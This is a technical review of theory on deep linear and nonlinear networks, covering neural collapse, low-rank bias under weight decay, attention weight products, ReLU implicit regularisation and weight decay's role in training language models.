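This agrees with Garrod and Keating's theorem that collapse is not optimal for K ≥ 4 with three or more layers, or for K ≥ 6 with two. For very deep networks, rank 2 is enough for any number of classes, because if we place the class vectors around a circle, each has its largest inner product with itself.

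Garrod and Keating offer a possible explanation for why trained networks so often collapse. They prove that when λ is small, the collapsed solutions are points of zero gradient with no direction of negative curvature, so gradient descent can stop there. Once the network is wide enough, the set of weights that compute a collapsed solution also has more dimensions than the set for any lower-rank solution. In their simulations, collapse became more likely with greater width and smaller λ. They present the link between the dimension of these sets and the outcome of training as a heuristic and do not prove it.

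### Residual connections lower the price of depth

Modern networks add the input of each block of layers back to its output. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that this largely removes the conflict between collapse and low rank. To multiply a number by 6, an ordinary chain of ten weights needs a sum of squared weights of at least 14.3. A residual chain of ten weights computes (1 + w)^10, which reaches 6 at w = 0.196, where the sum of squares is only 0.38. With 100 blocks the sum falls to 0.03. As depth grows, the blocks can move the features anywhere with almost no penalty, so only the penalty on the last layer still matters, and that penalty makes collapse optimal.

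The proof covers residual networks and transformers with a normalisation step and one weight matrix per nonlinear block. Standard blocks have two matrices, so the chain computes (1 + w²)^L. As depth grows, its sum of squared weights tends to 2 ln 6 ≈ 3.6 instead of zero, so the result needs a λ that shrinks with depth. With a constant λ, some datasets provably don't lead to collapse. In experiments with 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR10 and film reviews, all three measures improved with depth. The collapse result applies to classification. Collapse is not expected when a language model learns to predict text, because one context can have several correct continuations.

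### Products of matrices in attention

Standard transformers also contain products of weight matrices. In an attention layer, each position in a text has a vector, and the layer scores a pair of vectors x and x′ as (W_Q x)·(W_K x′), where W_Q is the query matrix and W_K is the key matrix. Only the product W_QᵀW_K affects the scores, so the two matrices form a two-layer linear network. For a given product, the smallest possible L2 penalty on the two matrices is twice the product's nuclear norm.

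The same holds for low-rank adapters, which people use to fine-tune large models by training few parameters. An adapter leaves a trained matrix M fixed and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, whose inner width r caps the rank of the change. A penalty on A and B therefore pulls the weights back towards M, not towards zero, and favours changes of low rank. This conclusion is derived from the nuclear-norm identity, not measured on trained adapters.

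Measurements of attention layers only partly agree with the theory. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that a weight decay of 1.0 during pretraining roughly halved the rank of the query-key product, while the default setting left it near full rank. The theory predicts that the rank should also fall for the product of the value matrix and the output projection, which determines what information moves between positions, but that rank stayed close to full even at 1.0. The theory assumes an L2 penalty, whereas language models usually train with AdamW, whose decoupled decay doesn't correspond to a fixed penalty.

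Training dynamics, as well as weight decay, may cause low rank. In the analysis in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025), the query and key matrices stay very small while the other layers learn. They then grow according to a linear differential equation that brings them towards low rank, much as a linear network leaves the origin along its strongest direction.

Other work measures the stable rank of single matrices, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) finds that stable ranks are far below the matrix dimensions in several language models. It also finds that they fall as weight decay gets stronger in a network with two hidden layers of width 10.

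A low stable rank doesn't mean that a matrix is nearly low-rank. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of 2 but a rank of 101. In the language model that *Q-First* (2026) examines, the query and key matrices have a stable rank of about 48 out of a possible 1,024. Reducing both to rank 48 raised the model's prediction loss by 1.92 bits per byte of text, and even at rank 512 the loss was 0.15 bits higher.

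It is also unclear whether a lower rank makes attention predict better. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that the work linking weight decay to a nuclear-norm penalty on the query-key product did not relate that penalty to generalisation.

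## Which findings have been argued to hold for fully nonlinear networks, and which fail?

Learning in stages and parts of the balance between layers carry over to many nonlinear networks. The bias towards low rank carries over less reliably. With weight decay, a weaker form of it holds, but without weight decay a small ReLU network can end at a solution of higher rank than necessary. No exact formula for the interpolant that training selects carries over to ReLU networks trained on squared error, even those with a single unit.

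### The case for starting with linear models

Nam and colleagues argue that researchers should work out what layered linear models can explain before they turn to activation functions. They point to the feedback between layers in the two-weight chain, where the size of each weight sets how fast the other changes. They trace four phenomena to this feedback: the sudden appearance of new abilities, neural collapse, the lazy and rich regimes, and grokking. A nonlinear network also multiplies the weights of its layers, so it should have the same feedback.

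They support this with a task that mixes many parity problems. In each problem, the answer depends on whether an even or an odd number of a few particular input bits are 1. Some problems come up far more often than others, with frequencies that follow a power law. The linear model receives the correct parity functions g_k ready-made and only has to weight them:

f(x) = Σ_k a_k b_k g_k(x).

Each skill then has its own two-weight chain and follows the logistic curve at a rate proportional to its frequency. If two skills start from the same weights, one that comes up a tenth as often takes ten times as long to appear. After calibration on the first skill alone, the model gave good predictions of how much training time, how much data and how many parameters a two-layer ReLU network would need to acquire the others.

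The model also shows how abrupt steps can add up to a smooth curve. If the k-th skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k², then by time t the model has learned roughly the first √t skills, and the remaining ones contribute an error proportional to 1/√t. Power laws of this kind are common in large language models.

The linear model's weakness is that its skills are built in, whereas the ReLU network has to discover which bits matter. Nam and colleagues reply that skills with very different frequencies are learned at different times, so the network can find the features for each one nearly separately. That would justify using the model to study when each skill is learned, but it doesn't explain how the network finds the features. They acknowledge that some phenomena may need nonlinear activations, and they say that nobody has yet fully explored where linear models stop working.

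Simon and colleagues argue more broadly that deep linear networks could play the role that the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom play in physics, where exact solutions give intuition for systems that can't be solved. Deep linear networks keep the saddles, the sharp transitions and the strong dependence on starting weights. They also note that the greedy order of learning resembles the way nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complex ones, though this is a resemblance and not a derivation. They concede that the solvable models which are nonlinear in both the data and the weights each capture only one part of the picture, and that no unified framework has emerged.

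### Wide networks that train like linear regression

Linearised networks offer another route from linear regression to nonlinear networks. Because they train like a linear regression on the gradients ∇f(x; θ_0) at the starting weights, only inner products of these gradients matter:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_0)·∇f(x′; θ_0).

This function is the neural tangent kernel. If training on squared error uses small steps and fits the data, the linearised network ends at

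f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f_0(X)),

where f_0 is the network's function at the start and K(X, X) holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. For a wide deep linear network with one output and Gaussian weights at the usual scale, K(x, x′) is close to L times x·x′. The formula then gives ordinary linear regression, as Du and Hu's result would suggest. With activations, K is a nonlinear function of the inputs.

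The formula gives the interpolant that requires the smallest change in the weights, the counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolant in linear regression. Because the change is measured from a random start, the weights themselves need not be small. Simon and colleagues report that this result can be used to accurately predict a linearised network's average test error from the architecture and the structure of the data.

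A small model that Nam and colleagues solve shows why width makes the linearisation accurate. Take a single input x with target x, and the network

f(x) = (x/Z) Σ_i a_i b_i,

with p pairs of weights and a constant Z. Let every weight start at 1 or −1, with as many positive products a_i b_i as negative ones, so that the network starts at zero. Gradient flow multiplies every weight in a positive pair by the same factor c and every weight in a negative pair by 1/c. It stops when (p/2Z)(c² − 1/c²) = 1. The growth of the positive pairs is:

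| Pairs p | Z = √p | Z = p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 55% |
| 100 | 5% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 55% |

With Z = √p, which corresponds to the usual initialisation, a wide network spreads the necessary change over so many weights that each one barely moves, whereas with Z = p every weight has to change a lot at any width. Simon and colleagues describe the same contrast in nonlinear networks, where even infinitely wide networks learn features if the output is divided by the width rather than by its square root.

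The kernel argument does not account for feature learning because K is fixed before the network sees any data. Suppose the target is the square of one unknown direction in a space of 100 inputs. A kernel method that treats all directions alike has to estimate the coefficients of 5,050 quadratic terms, although the direction has only 100 unknown entries. A network whose first layer turns towards the direction can avoid most of that estimation. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods on such targets, and they conclude that linearised models often overestimate how much data a network needs. They also cite recent evidence that language model fine-tuning takes place close to the linearised regime, so the kernel argument may be more accurate for fine-tuning than for training from scratch.

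An earlier argument expands the network around the end of training instead of the start. Near a minimum, a smooth network is approximately linear in its weights and its squared error is approximately quadratic, so the last stretch of training resembles linear regression. This explains little about which minimum training reaches. In the two-weight chain with target 1, the approximation around (2.06, 0.49) becomes accurate only when the weights are already near that point, and by then the starting weights have determined which part of the hyperbola the flow reaches. The approximation also fails over the long drift that weight decay causes, because the set of weights that fit the data exactly is curved.

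### What an activation function leaves unchanged

The conservation law for neighbouring linear layers is connected to the freedom to insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between them. A ReLU allows only a separate positive rescaling of each hidden unit, because [ct]₊ = c[t]₊ holds for c > 0. Gradient flow therefore conserves one number per hidden unit, the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. These numbers are the diagonal entries of W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_lW_lᵀ, and the rest of that matrix can change. Vardi reports a weaker version for whole layers, in which the difference between their squared norms stays constant. With weight decay, the diagonal entries still shrink as e^(−4λt).

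Because of the missing entries, the two layers can have different ranks. Let W_1 be the 2 × 2 identity and let W_2 have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Every hidden unit is balanced, since its incoming and outgoing weight vectors both have length 1. But W_1 has singular values 1 and 1, while W_2 has √2 and 0, so their ranks are 2 and 1. In a balanced linear network, the two layers would have the same singular values.

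In fully nonlinear networks, just as in linear ones, weight decay erases the part of W_1 that acts on directions orthogonal to all the training inputs, because each row of the loss gradient for W_1 is a linear combination of those inputs, whatever layers follow.

*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* offers an explanation for why adding the weights of two networks trained on different tasks often gives a network that performs well on both. If the inputs of the two tasks are perpendicular, then after long training with weight decay, the first layer trained on one task maps the other task's inputs almost to zero, so adding that layer's weights changes little on those inputs. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks with a fixed output layer and deep linear networks that start balanced.

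The experiments used ReLU networks with hidden layers of 1,000 and 100 units, trained for 100,000 steps. By the end, weight decay had reduced the unused part of the first layer's initial weights to about 0.00005 of its original size. The merged networks fitted both tasks nearly as well as the separate ones. Merging failed when the two tasks had the same inputs but different labels, and the merged networks did much worse when weight decay was too weak.

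### Learning in stages

Exact results on the order of learning now exist for some nonlinear networks. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study the directions along which a network represents a concept. For example, images may vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Many methods for inspecting or steering a network assume that the vector from circle to square is the same for red objects as for blue ones. Yang and colleagues track α, the cosine of the angle between the red and blue vectors, during training.

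In their two-layer linear network, α = (s − q)/(s + q), where s is the strength of shape in the hidden features and q is the strength of the interaction, meaning anything that distinguishes red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. Shape and the interaction each grow at a rate equal to the product of their strengths in the inputs and the targets. Let ν be the ratio of the interaction's product to that of shape.

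When ν = 0.04 and s and q both start at 0.001 in suitable units, α starts at 0 and climbs above 0.99 because shape grows much faster than the interaction. The interaction then catches up, and α falls towards (1 − √ν)/(1 + √ν), about 0.67. Smaller starting weights allow a higher peak, and added depth also raises α. The solution assumes that the output layer is always optimal for the current features, but it still reproduces a pattern that Yang and colleagues saw in a deep convolutional network trained on images of coloured shapes, where α also rose, fell and levelled off well below 1.

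They then extend the theory to infinitely wide nonlinear networks. With the erf activation, a smooth S-shaped function, training approximately follows the linear theory. With ReLU, α depends more on the arrangement of the inputs and less on the targets. Both activations make the concept directions less parallel than they were just before the activation. Yang and colleagues found this effect in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. Removing the activation there improved simple classifiers' ability to recognise a concept in a new context.

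*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tracked the singular values and vectors of weight matrices in image classifiers, image generators, speech recognisers and language models. The top singular vectors settled earlier in training than the rest, which is consistent with networks learning strong directions first. However, a singular vector of one weight matrix need not correspond to a direction of the target, so this observation doesn't test the formula for when each direction appears. For ReLU networks trained from small weights, the 2025 work on saddle-to-saddle dynamics covers only the first escape from the origin.

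### Low rank with weight decay

For linear classifiers with one output, weight decay forces every layer to have rank at most one. At a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, 2λW_k equals minus the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to W_k, where W_k is the weight matrix of the k-th layer and λ is the strength of the weight decay. That gradient is a column vector, which comes from the layers above, times a row vector, which comes from the data and the layers below. A column times a row has rank at most one, so W_k does too.

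With ReLUs, each training example switches on its own set of units, so the column vector differs between examples. The gradient is then a sum of up to n different rank-one matrices, and the proof no longer works. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* proves a weaker statement for ReLU networks without constant terms, trained on the logistic loss. For each layer, let q be the largest singular value divided by the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. This is 1 for a rank-one matrix and 0.1 for a matrix with a hundred equal singular values. At any non-zero point where the penalised gradient vanishes, the average of q over the L layers is at least

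√(2λ) · C^(−1/4 − 1/(2L)),

where C is the training loss without the penalty.

With three layers and λ = 0.005, the bound is 0.68 at a training loss of 0.01, so the layers are on average close to rank one. At a training loss of 0.1, it is only 0.26. The bound therefore gives almost no information unless the network fits the data well despite a substantial penalty.

The same work predicts that all layers of a ReLU network end up with equal norms. In two pretrained language models, Phi-2 with 2.8 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, the fully connected matrices and the combined query, key and value matrices had norms of a similar order. The output matrices of the attention layers did not, and the paper doesn't explain why. Transformers don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so neither result strictly tests it.

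Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, study two-layer ReLU networks trained on squared error with mini-batches. They claim that if the penalised gradient is small on every possible mini-batch, the first-layer matrix V is close to a matrix of rank at most two, or rank one when the penalty is constant. Their proof compares mini-batches. If the gradient is exactly zero on all of them, swapping one example for another leaves it at zero, so every example must contribute the same gradient, and each contribution must cancel the penalty by itself. One example's contribution has rank one, so V does too.

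The assumption is extremely strong, though. The contribution of example i is a column vector times the row x_iᵀ. If V is not zero and equals such a product for every example, all the training inputs have to be parallel. The approximate version bounds the distance from V to a rank-one matrix by 2B/μ times the largest mini-batch gradient, where B is the batch size and μ the penalty coefficient. If the data contain two perpendicular inputs, the same calculation shows that this bound is at least 70 per cent of the size of V, so the theorem implies almost nothing about rank. Chen and colleagues did observe low rank in their experiments, but only when they used weight decay, and this result needs a different explanation.

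Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) show in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* that when a deep enough ReLU network fits the data with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, its layers are on average close to rank one. They measure this with q, the ratio of a layer's spectral norm to its Frobenius norm, which is 1 for a rank-one layer. If some network with L′ layers fits the data and none of its layers has a Frobenius norm above B, then the average q of the minimum-norm network with L > L′ layers is at least B^(−L′/L). With L′ = 2 and B = 4, this bound is 0.76 for ten layers and 0.95 for fifty. As in a linear network, added layers need very little weight if they only pass on a few directions. Timor and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers with the largest margin. Vardi cautions, however, that gradient flow on such classifiers has only been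 proved to reach points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin, and these may not even be local optima.

### Without a penalty, a ReLU network can miss the low-rank solution

Timor and colleagues also proved a negative result for two-layer networks with two hidden ReLU units and two outputs, trained on two inputs. For example, the inputs could be x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), which are 127 degrees apart, with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network whose first layer has rank one can fit these data. If the two units have input weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the first responds only to x_1 and the second only to x_2, and the output layer can map each response to its target.

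Gradient flow from small weights does not find this solution. Suppose that one unit starts out active only on x_1 and the other only on x_2, as happens in about a quarter of random starts. Gradient flow can add only multiples of x_1 to the first unit's weights, and because the angle between x_1 and x_2 exceeds 90 degrees, this never makes the unit active on x_2. The two units end up pointing almost along x_1 and x_2, so the first layer has rank two. Timor and colleagues prove that, for all other small starts, the first layer also has rank two whenever the flow fits the data. Their theorem covers any two inputs of length 1 between 90 and 180 degrees apart, with linearly independent targets of length 1.

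Weight decay would not help here. In the limit of small initial weights, gradient flow finds a solution whose sum of squared weights is 4, while the smallest sum possible with a rank-one first layer is about 4.47. A linear network does no better on these data, because it has to map two independent inputs to two independent outputs and so needs rank two. The ReLU makes a lower-rank solution possible, but gradient flow doesn't find it.

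More of the linear theory holds when activations are smooth. In a two-layer linear network with K outputs, the gradient of the first layer is W_2ᵀRXᵀ, where R holds the current errors and X now has the inputs as its columns. This gradient has rank at most K. An activation φ multiplies each entry of W_2ᵀR by the slope φ′ at the corresponding hidden unit and example. If φ is smooth and the weights are small, these slopes are nearly equal, so the gradient stays close to rank K. For a ReLU, the slopes are 0 or 1 however small the weights are, and multiplying the entries by them can raise the rank.

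Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, prove a version of this. As in the linear networks that Yaras and colleagues studied earlier, the updates of the first layer fall mostly in a subspace of dimension 2K, determined by the starting weights and the first gradient. The restriction is exact for linear networks, but for these nonlinear ones the theorem only bounds the change outside the subspace at each step, and the bound grows as the main directions of the gradient turn away from their initial positions. The theorem assumes whitened inputs, orthogonal starting weights, a fixed second layer and no weight decay.

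In an experiment by Xu and colleagues with 32 inputs and 4 classes, 24 of the first layer's 32 singular directions changed much more slowly with a smooth activation called ELU than with ReLU. Change was also concentrated in a few directions in deeper networks, with cross-entropy loss and with optimisers such as Adam. Xu and colleagues also built networks with low-rank layers, which matched ordinary networks on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 if they started in the predicted subspaces. The change in the weights has low rank, but the trained matrix itself has low rank only if the starting weights were tiny, because the remaining directions keep roughly their starting size.

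### One ReLU unit has no fixed preference

For a diagonal linear network, the function Q_α determines which interpolant gradient flow selects, whatever the data. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, asked whether such a function exists for a single ReLU unit, f(x) = [w·x]₊. One does exist for a strictly increasing activation, because the span argument still holds and training ends at the interpolating weights closest to the start. For a ReLU trained from zero, they proved that no useful function of this kind exists.

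Their example has three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. The first two examples force w_1 = 5 and w_2 = −1. For any γ > 0, the third only requires w_3 ≤ 1, because the unit then outputs zero. The interpolant of smallest norm is (5, −1, 0). Gradient flow ends somewhere else:

| γ | Final w_3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about −0.04 |
| 2 | about −0.11 |
| 5 | about −0.21 |

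Early in training w_2 is positive, so the unit is active on the third input although its target is zero, and the error pushes w_3 down. Later w_2 falls, the unit switches off for that input, and w_3 stops changing. A larger γ pushes w_3 down harder while the unit is active.

All three data sets have the same interpolants. If gradient flow always converged to an interpolant that minimises some function of the weights, that function would take its smallest value among the interpolants at all three end points, so it would be equal there. Vardi and Shamir extend this argument to show that the function must be constant everywhere except possibly at zero. For a network with one hidden ReLU unit and a trained output weight, they show that the only bias such a function can describe is towards balance between the two layers.

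The outcome is still constrained. At γ = 5 the end point is less than 0.1 per cent longer than the minimum-norm interpolant, and Vardi and Shamir prove that if the flow for a single ReLU unit reaches an interpolant, its weights are at most twice as long as those of the shortest one. A bound like this is enough for standard guarantees about prediction. Vardi adds that two-layer ReLU networks with suitable starting weights reach the smallest norm when the training inputs are perpendicular to each other. Norm minimisation may therefore hold approximately in a wider range of cases, even though it fails as an exact rule.

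### What a linear network cannot see

With squared error, a linear network receives only limited information about its data. With the examples as the rows of X and Y, the risk is

C(A) = (1/n) [tr(A XᵀX Aᵀ) − 2 tr(A XᵀY)] + constant,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Training therefore depends on the data only through the covariances XᵀX and XᵀY. Two data sets with the same covariances train a linear network in exactly the same way, even if one contains structure that the other lacks.

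The simplest example has the four inputs (±1, ±1) and the target x_1x_2. Neither input correlates with the target, so the best linear map is zero, and a linear network can't do better at any depth or starting scale. Two ReLU units compute the target exactly, since x_1x_2 = [x_1 + x_2]₊ + [−x_1 − x_2]₊ − 1. The parity tasks of Nam and colleagues extend this example to more bits. A linear network trained on the raw bits would learn none of them, which is why their model needs the skills to be prebuilt.

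Linear models may also miss features of the loss surface. Yunis studied mode connectivity, where paths of low loss can connect separately trained networks, and found it more complex and more general than researchers had expected. He argues that mode connectivity distinguishes neural networks from earlier simple models. His explanation still relies on the singular values and vectors of the weight matrices, so the tools of linear theory remain useful even where its equations don't apply.

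### Language models rarely fit their training data

Most of the linear theory of weight decay concerns networks that fit every training example, where the penalty determines which of the possible exact fits is selected. Large language models are typically trained on each piece of text about once and never fit it exactly. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024) that weight decay has a different role in these models.

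They trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on web text for 50,000 steps. Even without weight decay, the loss on new text was almost the same as the training loss, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Weight decay instead lowered the final training loss. Their explanation uses a simplified version of Adam in which every weight moves by the same amount η per step. The direction of the weight vector w then turns by an amount proportional to η/‖w‖. By keeping ‖w‖ small, weight decay keeps this effective step size large late in training.

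To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without weight decay but adjusted its step size to give the same η/‖w‖ at every step. With numbers stored in full 32-bit precision, it reproduced the whole loss curve of the model with weight decay. In the 16-bit format that most large models use, the adjusted runs diverged. With a longer context and a step size of 0.001, all three runs without weight decay diverged in that format, while weight decay kept training stable. These are small models, and they say they could not run truly large experiments.

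Still, with a decay coefficient of 0.1 and their schedule of step sizes, a weight that the loss never corrects shrinks about fivefold over the run. With 0.3 it shrinks more than a hundredfold. The linear theory's results on unused directions could therefore apply within a single pass, even though its results on drifting along a set of interpolants can't. Either this shrinkage or the larger effective step size could explain why strong weight decay lowered the rank of the query-key product in the 2026 experiments of *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*.

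Image classifiers do fit their training data, but weight decay's effect on the weight norm doesn't explain its benefit there either. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with weight decay, using a small or a large initial step size, and then continued all runs with the same small step. The runs ended with the same weight norm and training loss, but those with large initial steps had lower test error.

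D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that weight decay stops the classification loss from falling to zero, so mini-batch noise keeps steering the network towards functions that are less sensitive to changes in the weights. In their experiments on the small-image dataset Tiny ImageNet, the test error depended mainly on the product of step size and weight decay, and was lowest at an intermediate value. In linear networks, too, mini-batch noise and weight decay together can select a solution that the penalised objective alone would not. But Wang and Jacot's result for linear networks concerns rank, whereas D'Angelo and colleagues measured the size of the network's gradient with respect to its weights.
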